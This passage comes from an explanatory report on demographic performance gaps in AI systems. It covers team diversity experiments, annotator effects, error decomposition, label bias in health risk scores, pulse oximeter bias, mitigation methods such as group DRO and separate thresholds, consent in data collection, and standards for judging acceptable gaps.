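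Whether women's share is growing depends on who is counted. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that women's share of LinkedIn members with AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including China, finds that women's share has stayed flat since 2010 in almost all of them. In 2025 it ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and was 27.7% in the United States.

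Figures on ethnicity are older and cover whole companies, so the shares on AI teams could be higher or lower. Good Jobs First, a group that monitors corporate subsidies, averaged figures from the official filings of Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, mostly from 2022. Black women made up 2.1% of professional staff and Latina women 2.2%. At Google, 5.7% of US employees were Black in 2024, according to HR Brew (2025), a news site for personnel managers. Black people make up about 13% of the US population.

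Updating such figures is becoming harder. Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback Widens* (2025) reports that three of the largest AI developers stopped releasing workforce diversity data. HR Brew found that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia still published reports in 2025. The share of large US companies disclosing key diversity figures fell that year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025). Disclosure of figures on women fell the most, while disclosure of ethnic minorities' share of the whole workforce held steady.

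The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission collects workforce forms from employers but can't legally publish an individual company's form. A growing number of leading companies had voluntarily released theirs, but Fortune (2026) reports that this trend has begun to reverse. Without those forms, outside researchers can't check whether companies with more diverse staff build systems that work more equally.

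### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest experiment on programmers' backgrounds. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from biographical details on a job application. Sixty were freelancers, and the rest were on a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so the researchers could compare 8.2 million predictions with real scores.

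They assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Biased sample | None |
| Representative sample | None |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting for a biased sample |

The biased sample consisted of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. The researchers also randomly varied the engineers' incentives within each condition. They tested for discrimination directly by having the programs score applicants who were identical except for their sex.

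Most of the bias came from the training data. Engineers who had the representative sample wrote less biased programs, and about a third of that benefit came about because better data led them to work harder. They spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives.

The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making the predictions less erratic, and had little effect on bias. Engineers who understood and applied the technical guide reduced bias, but most who received it didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

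Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test about gender and careers. But errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by sex, so two men tended to make mistakes about the same people. A VentureBeat article said that individual engineers were all about equally biased, although its headline said that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias.

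The correlation matters if a company averages several programs' predictions. Suppose Adam, Ben and Clara each write a program that is always wrong by 10 points. The table shows their errors for four applicants.

| Program | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Ben | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Clara | +10 | +10 | −10 | −10 |
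| Average of Adam and Ben | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Average of Adam and Clara | +10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Averaging Adam's predictions with Ben's changes nothing, because Adam and Ben make the same mistakes. Averaging Adam's with Clara's cuts the typical error from 10 points to 5, although Clara is no more accurate than Ben.

Real programs fall between these extremes. If two programs have the same mean squared error, E, no overall tendency to guess too high or too low, and a correlation of r between their errors, then:

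mean squared error of the average = E × (1 + r)/2

If E is 100, the average has an error of 90 when r is 0.8 and 60 when r is 0.2. The experiment's summary doesn't include the actual correlations.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the programs share. If all three programs also rated women 5 points too low, so would every average of them. Cowgill and colleagues found that averaging across demographic groups improved predictions overall, but that doesn't show that it narrowed the gap between men and women.

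The experiment is good evidence that a woman given the same data and the same task as a man won't automatically write a fairer program. It is much weaker evidence about real teams, because the engineers worked separately and the researchers created "teams" afterwards by averaging their predictions. The engineers also had no say over earlier decisions, such as where to collect data, which a person's background seems more likely to influence. Only about 5% of the engineers (roughly 20 people across four conditions) were Black or Latino, too few to support any conclusion about those groups.

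### An experiment with 27 pairs of students

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied one of those earlier decisions, the decision about which features to build. They asked 27 pairs of software students to score each of 24 proposed features of an AI system for approving loans, from 1 (don't build it) to 4 (high priority). Eight features would make the system fairer, eight risked making it unfair and eight were neutral. One of the risky features would give applicants from low-income neighbourhoods extra scrutiny.

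The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their backgrounds only after the task. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in 14 both were heterosexual. The table gives the average number of features per pair.

| Decision | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a fair feature top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Rejected an unfair feature (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
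| Total of these good decisions (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Rejected a fair feature or gave an unfair one top priority (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs rejected about one more unfair feature than the other pairs, but they gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones. Overall they made 0.42 more good decisions out of 16. Both kinds of pair gave top priority to roughly one and a half unfair features, so the difference in rejections came from features that the other pairs gave a middling score.

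The paper's title claims more than these results can support. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was so small, and a gap of 0.42 could easily be chance. They collected information on six characteristics, including sex, race and disability, but analysed only sexual orientation, for the sensible reason that it split the pairs into groups of similar size. Another characteristic might have given the opposite result. The students who identified as LGBTQIA+ may also have differed from the others in sex or in how much they already cared about fairness. Nobody built the loan system, so the study can't show whether either set of choices would have led to more equal results for applicants.

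### People who label data and rate answers

Many people besides its engineers shape a model. Annotators decide which comments count as abusive or which X-rays show disease, and the model learns to reproduce their decisions. Other workers compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce more of the kind those workers prefer. A participant quoted in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* pointed out that someone labelling data may rely on their own perception.

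Annotation projects usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which can erase a minority's view. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of everyone else find a comment offensive, and the group makes up 10% of annotators. Overall, 35% of annotators would call the comment offensive. The table shows how often a majority vote of three annotators would label it offensive.

| Share of annotators from the group | Chance that each annotator calls the comment offensive | Chance that the majority does |
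|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 28% |
| 50% | 55% | 57% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

Recruiting annotators in proportion to the population would therefore leave the comment labelled harmless most of the time. A developer could keep all the votes instead of only the winning label, and train the model to predict how each group would react.

Annotators from different groups sometimes rate the same content differently. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal and colleagues gave the same online comments to three pools of American raters: African Americans, people who identified as LGBTQ, and people who were neither. Many of the comments mentioned those groups. The pools differed significantly in how they rated comments for attacks on people's identity.

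Annotators' beliefs matter as well as their identity. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, but more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A company that selected annotators only by race would miss these differences in belief. It might do better to check whether annotators understand the dialect and can recognise an insult in it.

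For other tasks, an annotator's background may make little difference. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (2022), Biester and colleagues compared men's and women's labels in four language datasets and mostly found no significant differences. The datasets included both subjective tasks, such as judging the emotion in a text, and more factual ones. A developer therefore has to check for disagreement on each task before deciding whose labels to seek.

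In the LinkedIn figures, women hold about half of US annotation jobs, but that share is a poor measure of their influence because annotators usually follow instructions that someone else has written. If the instructions offer only "male" and "female" as labels, even a diverse group of annotators can't record anyone as non-binary.

### Panels, testers and auditors

A company can learn about a group without hiring its members as engineers. This matters most for small groups, because no team can include someone from every one of them. A team of 20 people chosen at random has only an 18% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

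One colleague also can't represent the variety within a group. Suppose a voice assistant fails for one in 20 people who stammer. The table shows the chance that at least one tester who stammers experiences the failure.

| People who try it | Chance that at least one experiences the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

This understates what a colleague can contribute, because someone who stammers may know from friends or a support group how other people's speech varies. Even so, paid testers are much better at finding uncommon failures, and a large group of them can measure how common a failure is. In the competition that Zheng and colleagues organised, developers greatly improved speech recognition for people with several conditions by training on recordings of their speech. This didn't require any of the developers to have those conditions.

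Testers usually join a project when a version is ready to test. By then a company may have spent a year on a voice assistant that people who can't speak can't use. A colleague or a panel of users could have asked for a text option at the start. In interviews by de Souza Santos and colleagues, several people said that leaving groups out of the early stages raises costs later, although the study didn't measure those costs.

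A panel costs less than a permanent hire and can include people from several groups, but the company decides when to consult it, what to ask and whether to act on the answer. An employee can raise a problem that nobody thought to ask about, and can still be there if managers postpone fixing it. But the employee depends on those managers for a job, which may discourage criticism.

Outside auditors don't have that problem, and they can publish what they find. All three companies named in the Gender Shades audit later reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women. But outsiders often have to wait until a product is released, and they may be unable to examine its training data. They can also test only for groups they have thought of, so an audit team needs varied knowledge just as a development team does.

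These methods suit different stages of a project. If a company doesn't yet know what to build, it should involve people from the affected groups as staff or as a panel with real influence. Once it has a working system, it needs enough testers to measure error rates, regardless of who is on the team. No experiment has compared hiring with spending the same money on panels, testers or audits.

### The burden on minority staff

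A company that relies on minority employees to spot unequal performance may give them extra work on top of their normal jobs. In 1994 the psychologist Amado Padilla called a similar burden on ethnic minority academics "cultural taxation". Universities expected them to sit on diversity committees and advise on minority issues, often without credit.

If teams have to consult engineers from an under-represented group, each of those engineers will do more advising the fewer of them there are. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers in 100 teams, and 20 of the engineers are Black. If every team has to consult a Black engineer for three hours a week, each of the 20 will advise five teams, which will take 15 hours a week. If the company promotes people for the software they write, this work will hold the 20 back, even though the company says it values their knowledge. The other 980 engineers may also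 come to think that unequal performance is someone else's responsibility.

The arrangement also treats an engineer's background as expertise. A Black engineer from London may know little about African American English, and a specialist in speech recognition may not want to spend a career discussing race.

Companies can avoid much of this by making every team test its system on each affected group, paying outside testers, and counting advice to other teams as part of a volunteer's normal workload. They would still have good reason to recruit fairly, because women and minorities have a claim to jobs that pay $223,000 a year whether or not hiring them leads to fairer systems.

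Assigning people to teams by identity would also require them to disclose that identity. Magalhães and colleagues asked students about their sexual orientation anonymously and only after the task, because they thought it wrong to expect people to disclose it on request. An employer that wanted an LGBTQ engineer on every team couldn't ask anonymously, because it would need to know which engineers to assign.

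## Which gaps does better data close, and which have other causes?

A development team, whatever its makeup, has to find out why its system does worse for a group before it can choose a remedy. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) proposed splitting each group's error into noise, variance and bias.

Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the information it has. If two patients have identical records and only one dies, any model that relies on those records will be wrong about one of them. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) explains that expert disagreement about the right label for an image also counts as noise. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set, and it is larger when there are few examples. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that remains however many examples there are,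 because the model is too simple to fit the right rule.

In the clinic described earlier, group B's loss of 81 under the shared cutoff was bias, and its loss of 1 under a separate cutoff was variance.

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts. In this invented example, the figures are average squared errors:

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
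|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 | 8 | 3 | Measure something more informative |
| Bias | 1 | 3 | 2 | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 1 | 6 | 5 | Collect more examples, especially from B |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 10 | |

Unlimited data would remove the variance and halve the gap, from 10 to 5. The parts of the gap can also cancel each other out. If A's noise were 15, both groups would have a total error of 17, so an auditor would see no gap even though B still had too few examples.

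If the groups differ in noise, a model can equalise their errors only with better information or by making predictions for the better-served group worse than they need to be (levelling down).

### Finding out which part is to blame

Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on many random samples of the data and checking how much its predictions change. They can also train it on increasingly large samples and plot each group's error. If a group's curve is still falling, more data should help. The error that remains once the curve flattens is noise plus bias. These are hard to separate, but a drop in error after switching to a more flexible model would point to bias.

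Chen, Johansson and Sontag trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. With all the training data, the model missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women, and it wrongly classified 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women as high earners. The researchers projected that unlimited data of the same kind would shrink the false negative gap from 6 points to about 4 and leave the false positive gap at about 8.

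A search for groups that the available information described badly found a gap among managers and executives. The model failed to identify 41.2% of high-earning women in these jobs as high earners, but only 15.7% of high-earning men. "Manager" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay. If so, recording the kind of manager would help more than adding more people to the data.

A second test, on the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, shows why a group's size is a poor guide to the cause of a performance gap. Predictions of death had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the total, while White patients made up 70.8%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

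Chen, Johansson and Sontag's method assumes that the recorded outcomes are the right ones to predict. Their study explicitly leaves out the problem of biased labels, so a developer could follow the method perfectly and still miss the cause of a serious gap.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that produces these scores. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for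 White patients.

The algorithm didn't use race, and it accurately predicted the next year's medical costs, as its developers had trained it to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of illnesses, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients.

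Adding more Black patients to the training data would have made the cost predictions more precise without closing this gap. Changing the label, meaning the outcome the model is trained to predict, did help. Obermeyer and colleagues used the same patients and the same method to train new models on different labels. Of the 3% of patients ranked highest-risk by the model that predicted total cost, 14.1% were Black. The share was 26.7% for the model that predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. This second model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

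The study's better-known estimate is that fixing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until Black and White patients at the selection cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

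Doctors could add lower-scoring patients, but this corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

Collecting more facts about each patient can even make this kind of error worse, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues. For example, people who live far from a hospital may spend less on care than equally ill people who live nearby. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but give lower scores to people who have trouble reaching a doctor.

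### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The most reliable alternative is testing blood from an artery. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 903 intensive care patients in England, using five models of oximeter that the National Health Service had given people to use at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. The study measured skin tone with an instrument instead of using ethnicity or a colour chart.

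At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This could affect whether a patient seeks help, because the health service told people at home to do so if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or less, a reading above 94% would have falsely reassured the patient. Depending on the oximeter, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings at these true levels were above 94% on light skin, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin. All the patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can worsen the error, so the gap may be smaller for people at home.

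*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a faulty measurement can enter an AI system as an input, as a label or as the standard for judging its accuracy. In the last case, a test would count the model as correct whenever it repeated the oximeter's mistake. Sleep studies carry this risk. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, when airflow was used to define breathing events, scoring based on oxygen readings picked up about 20% fewer of them in Black participants than in white ones. A model trained on oxygen-based scores would learn to undercount breathing events in Black patients too.

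Recruiting more dark-skinned patients and measuring them with the same oximeters would add readings with the same error. If the new records also included arterial blood tests, developers could estimate the error and correct some of it. A better sensor would help everyone who uses an oximeter, whether or not they also use AI.

The FDA warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which recommends testing each device on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. The international standard at the time of Martin and colleagues' study required ten people and didn't mention skin tone. But the draft would accept a 1.5-point difference in readings between skin tones, as large as the worst that Martin and colleagues found. They suggest that stricter criteria may be necessary.

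For oximeters already on sale, Undark (2025) reports that manufacturers could submit new test results for the FDA to review within 30 days, and that the agency proposed publishing a list of devices that had been through this review. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still describes the guidance as a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing the guidance was a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027. Its recommendations won't be binding even after it is finished.

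### Collecting more examples and reweighting

Collecting more examples from a group is the obvious remedy when the labels and measurements are sound and the group's error is still falling as data is added. Chen, Johansson and Sontag used book reviews to predict ratings and found an average squared error of 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. They projected that adding reviews from the less represented sex could eliminate the gap.

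Each new example helps less as the collection grows. In the clinic with separate cutoffs, going from 100 to 200 patients cuts group B's expected loss by 0.5, and the next 100 cut it by only 0.17. It also matters which examples developers add, as Rikhye and colleagues found when they favoured rare skin conditions.

Reweighting needs no new people and can reduce the bias that comes from fitting one rule mainly to the majority. The side effect is higher variance, because the result depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

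effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 900 patients have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 9, the effective sample size is 1,800² / 9,000 = 360, so an estimate from these 1,000 patients is about as precise as one from 360 patients with equal weights. Any mistake in the smaller group's records also counts nine times as much.

### Training for the worst-served group

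Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst at the time, rather than the average error. In the clinic with one cutoff, it would choose 55 instead of 51. Unlike reweighting with fixed weights, it responds to a group's error rather than its size.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually points to the right answer. In one, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The other two tasks were the hair-colour task described earlier, in which blond men are rare, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows accuracy on new examples.

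| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO stopped early | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, group DRO stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

Group DRO alone didn't help the worst-served groups in the hair-colour task and helped them little in the sentence task. As in Byrd and Lipton's experiments with weights, the networks had memorised nearly all their training examples, so there was no worst group left in the training data to help. Stopping training early prevented this. Stopping ordinary training early didn't help the worst-served groups, so the improvement came from combining group DRO with early stopping. The combination lowered overall accuracy by between 1 and 4 points.

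How much group DRO improves accuracy depends on the starting point, though. With ordinary training on the same celebrity photographs, Idrissi and colleagues later got nearly twice Sagawa and colleagues' accuracy for the worst-served group. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, group DRO only narrowly beat cutting all groups to the same size.

A model can also do well on a small group in training and badly on it afterwards. In one version of the bird task, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding a penalty to each group's training error, equal to a constant divided by the square root of the group's size. A group of 56 gets ten times the penalty of a group of 5,600, so training continues to favour it even after its measured error is low.

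Group DRO requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, though not each later user's group. It also works badly when the worst group's problem is noise. In the first table in this section, B's noise of 8 is higher than A's total error of 7, so group DRO would minimize only B's error, however small the gains, and could let A's error rise until it matched B's.

### Synthetic images

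Developers can also create pictures of an under-represented group with a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling those it learned from. Sagers, Diao and colleagues produced 458,920 artificial images of skin disease for *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (2023). Adding them to the training data made classifiers more accurate when real images were scarce. The gains levelled off beyond about ten artificial images for each real one, and were much smaller than those from adding real images.

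Ktena and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, which reports smaller gaps between groups in tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin images. Their generative models could also learn from unlabelled images, which gave them information the original classifiers lacked. In the chest X-ray study by Jackson, Yan and Malin, by contrast, artificial images did far less to close the racial gap than repeating scarce real images.

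A generative model trained on 20 photos of a disease on dark skin can vary the lighting and the position of the rash, but it can't reliably show a form of the disease that wasn't in those photos. Darkening pictures of light skin can also be misleading, because inflammation that looks red on light skin may look purple or brown on dark skin. Developers should therefore keep artificial images out of the test set, where they could make a model look better than it is.

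### Separate thresholds

A developer can keep the same model and use a different threshold for each group. Whether this works depends on why the results differ. In the following example, sick people tend to score higher than healthy people, and the scores in every category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Group | Average score, sick | Average score, healthy | Threshold | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged |
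|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 16% | 16% |
| B | 65 | 45 | 60 | 31% | 7% |
| B | 65 | 45 | 55 | 16% | 16% |
| C | 65 | 50 | 60 | 31% | 16% |
| C | 65 | 50 | 55 | 16% | 31% |

Everyone in group B scores five points too low, so lowering the threshold by five points for that group solves the problem completely. In group C, the model is worse at telling sick people from healthy ones, so a lower threshold would miss fewer sick people but cause more false alarms. Pulse oximeters have both problems to some degree. They read too high on dark skin, which a different threshold could offset, but Martin and colleagues found that they also tended to be worse overall at distinguishing low from normal oxygen in people with dark skin.

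Separate thresholds take little effort and no retraining, but the system has to know each person's group when it makes a decision. Some related methods equalise error rates by randomly changing some people's predictions. Chen, Johansson and Sontag consider this unjustifiable in tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is, because it deliberately gives some patients a worse prediction than the model could provide.

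### Sony's consent-based image set

All these remedies need trustworthy test data, but for years most large collections of photos of people came from the web without the subjects' consent. In 2025 Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories.

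Sony hired companies to recruit the participants, who agreed to specific uses of their images and received at least the local minimum wage. Participants can later withdraw consent and have their images removed. The team edited bystanders out of the pictures. Participants gave their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so the researchers didn't have to guess these from appearance. The records also describe features such as hairstyle, lighting and pose, which helps testers look for the cause of a gap.

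Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing systems for tasks such as detecting and verifying faces. Some were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. The researchers linked this to greater variety in hairstyles, an explanation that agrees with Albiero and Bowyer's findings on face recognition. They also tested models that answer questions about images, and one sometimes gave stereotyped answers to neutral questions about a person's job, such as describing the person as a sex worker or drug dealer. More photos of a group wouldn't necessarily fix that, because the model could have learned the stereotype from text.

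FHIBE is a tool for finding gaps and is far too small to train a large model. It has an average of about 24 people per country, so one person's result can change a country's error rate by about four percentage points. Because FHIBE requires consent, people who distrust technology companies may refuse to take part, and results can change slightly when participants withdraw. Careful recruitment is also expensive, so it is hard for smaller organisations to copy.

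### When collection harms the people it is meant to help

In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had offered people $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Google wanted the face unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone to work for people with darker skin. Several people who worked on the project said managers sent teams to find homeless people in Atlanta, and told the teams to hurry people through the consent form or describe the scan as a game. Google suspended the work and said it was investigating.

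A developer could have defended the project's aim with almost any of the face recognition evidence earlier in this report. The harm came from how the contractors reportedly recruited people. Someone who badly needs $5 can't easily refuse, and people haven't agreed to give a company a record of their face if they think the scan is a game.

IBM had made a different mistake that January, when it released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photos meant to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The photos came from Flickr under licences that allowed reuse, but NBC News found that people in the pictures hadn't been told. The licences covered the photographers' copyright but didn't show that the people photographed had agreed to anything.

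Pressure to contribute data can also be less obvious. Duell-Piening's Verfassungsblog essay gives the example of an essential service that demands personal information it doesn't need from people who have nowhere else to go. Developers looking for scarce data will make the most requests to the smallest groups, which often have the most to lose from disclosure.

### Should a group want to be recognised?

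Some critics reject the goal of closing the gap when the system is used for surveillance. Nabil Hassein (2017) argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* that Black people have no reason to help build technology that makes it easier for the state to watch them. On this view, Black people who contributed photos would be improving a tool that police use disproportionately against them. Kusner and Loftus (2020) similarly argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical problems unsolved.

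One reply is that police already use these systems, and errors don't protect people from them. The algorithms in NIST's 2019 study were good at finding Black people in US police photos but also more likely to mistake them for someone else. A more accurate search might have prevented the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, both Black men.

That reply assumes that better accuracy won't lead to more searches. If a developer halves the false positive rate and police respond by running three times as many searches, the number of false matches rises by 50%, and many more people come under surveillance. Whether this happens depends on what the police are allowed to do with the algorithm, so testing the algorithm can't settle the question.

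The case for including a group in the data is much stronger when people choose to use a system and can stop, as when they unlock a phone or dictate a message. For police searches, including a group in test data is easier to justify than including it in training data, because a test can show that a system is too inaccurate to use, and a city can then refuse to buy it.

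## How large a gap could be acceptable when errors do serious harm?

A city or hospital willing to reject an AI system that performs worse for some groups has to decide what it would accept. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several standards, which can lead to different choices even in a simple case.

Suppose a hospital wants to get better at detecting a serious disease in two groups of patients, A and B. Each group has 1,000 sick patients a year, and every option produces the same number of false alarms. The table shows the share of sick patients each option misses.

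| Option | Missed in A | Missed in B | Difference | Ratio | Patients missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 10% | 14% | 4 points | 1.4 | 240 |
| System X | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 3 | 160 |
| System Y | 12% | 12% | 0 points | 1 | 240 |
| System Z, at extra cost | 4% | 8% | 4 points | 2 | 120 |

X finds more sick patients in both groups than the clinicians do, but it doubles the gap. Y has no gap, but moving from X to Y is levelling down, because Y misses 80 more patients in A than X does and finds no more in B.

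### Five standards

The simplest standard is equal error rates, which only Y meets. Two people with the same disease have an equal claim to a diagnosis, whatever group they belong to. A gap can also be a sign of bias. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives the example of a class in which every student deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group. Grades across the whole class would vary little, so only a comparison between the groups would reveal the bias.

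A useless system can have equal error rates. A program that called everyone healthy would miss every case in both groups, and *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that such constant predictions satisfy common measures of equality. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) points out that when one group's data is noisier than the other's, developers can reach a gap of zero only by doing harm.

Equal averages don't give individuals equal chances either. Y's 12% for group B could mean that half the group faces a 24% risk of a missed diagnosis and the other half none. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi make this kind of objection to a philosophical defence of equal error rates, arguing that the principle behind that defence concerns the chances of actual individuals.

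A second standard sets a minimum level of performance for every group. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. Equal shares of four units would save no one, while unequal shares could save eight people. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for developers, includes an example in which a program for skin images must find at least 70% of the positive cases in each group.

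The result depends on where the hospital sets the minimum standard. If it allows a miss rate of up to 12%, X, Y and Z all pass. At 10%, only Z passes, and at 5%, none do. At 12%, the standard also gives the hospital no reason to prefer Z to Y, although Z would find 120 more patients a year.

Another approach is to prioritize the worst-served group by choosing the option with the lowest error rate for whichever group fares worst. This resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the least advantaged group as well off as possible. The hospital would choose Z, since 8% is lower than 12%. If Z weren't available, X and Y would tie at 12%. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) adds a rule against unnecessary harm, which would exclude Y because X is better for A and no worse for B.

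This priority can seriously harm other people. Suppose system W misses 10% of cases in A and 11% in B. It would rank above X because it would find 10 more patients in B, even though it would miss 60 more in A. Harm can also go unnoticed under this standard when it falls on people in a group that does well on average. If X missed half the cases in a small community that supplied 5% of A's patients, A's average miss rate could still be 4%, and the hospital would concentrate on B. For such reasons, Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals.

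A more cautious standard is that no group should be worse off than under present practice, so that no group has a reason to want the old arrangement back. X and Z pass, but Y fails because A's miss rate would rise from 10% to 12%. But present practice may itself be unfair. If clinicians miss 14% of cases in B because B's clinics are short of staff, a system that missed 13.9% would still pass.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, and concludes that this makes levelling down impossible. Whether it does depends on the baseline. If the baseline is current practice, a system that missed 10% in A and 12% in B would rank above Z because its gap is only two points, even though it would miss 100 more patients a year.

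The fifth standard is the smallest gap achievable at reasonable cost. If the hospital counts missed diagnoses as a cost, it would choose Z if the extra cost is reasonable and X if it isn't. If it counts only money, it might choose Y. This standard requires developers to look for improvements without demanding the impossible, and sometimes they can narrow the gap without making the model less useful. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports a search among models trained on census data that found some that were both less unequal and more useful, though with other types of model the search made the results less useful.

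A developer could go on searching forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, calculate when to stop. Retraining a model with different random choices changes the gap slightly, so a developer can train many versions and keep the best. Training another is worthwhile if:

expected reduction in the gap > cost of training one model / value of reducing the gap by one point

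If a model costs $500 to train and a one-point reduction in the gap is worth $10,000, the developer should stop training new models when the next one is likely to reduce the gap by less than 0.05 points. In tests on credit and housing data, after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. These tests measured gaps in how often each group received a favourable decision, but the method also works for error rates.

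Nobody has settled what a one-point reduction is worth, and Hays and colleagues find that US regulators are inconsistent about how much cost is reasonable. A cost test also disadvantages small groups. If Z costs an extra $2 million a year and finds 40 more patients in B than X does, each extra diagnosis costs $50,000. If B had only 100 sick patients a year, Z would find only four more, and each extra diagnosis would cost $500,000.

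| Standard | Hospital's choice |
|---|---|
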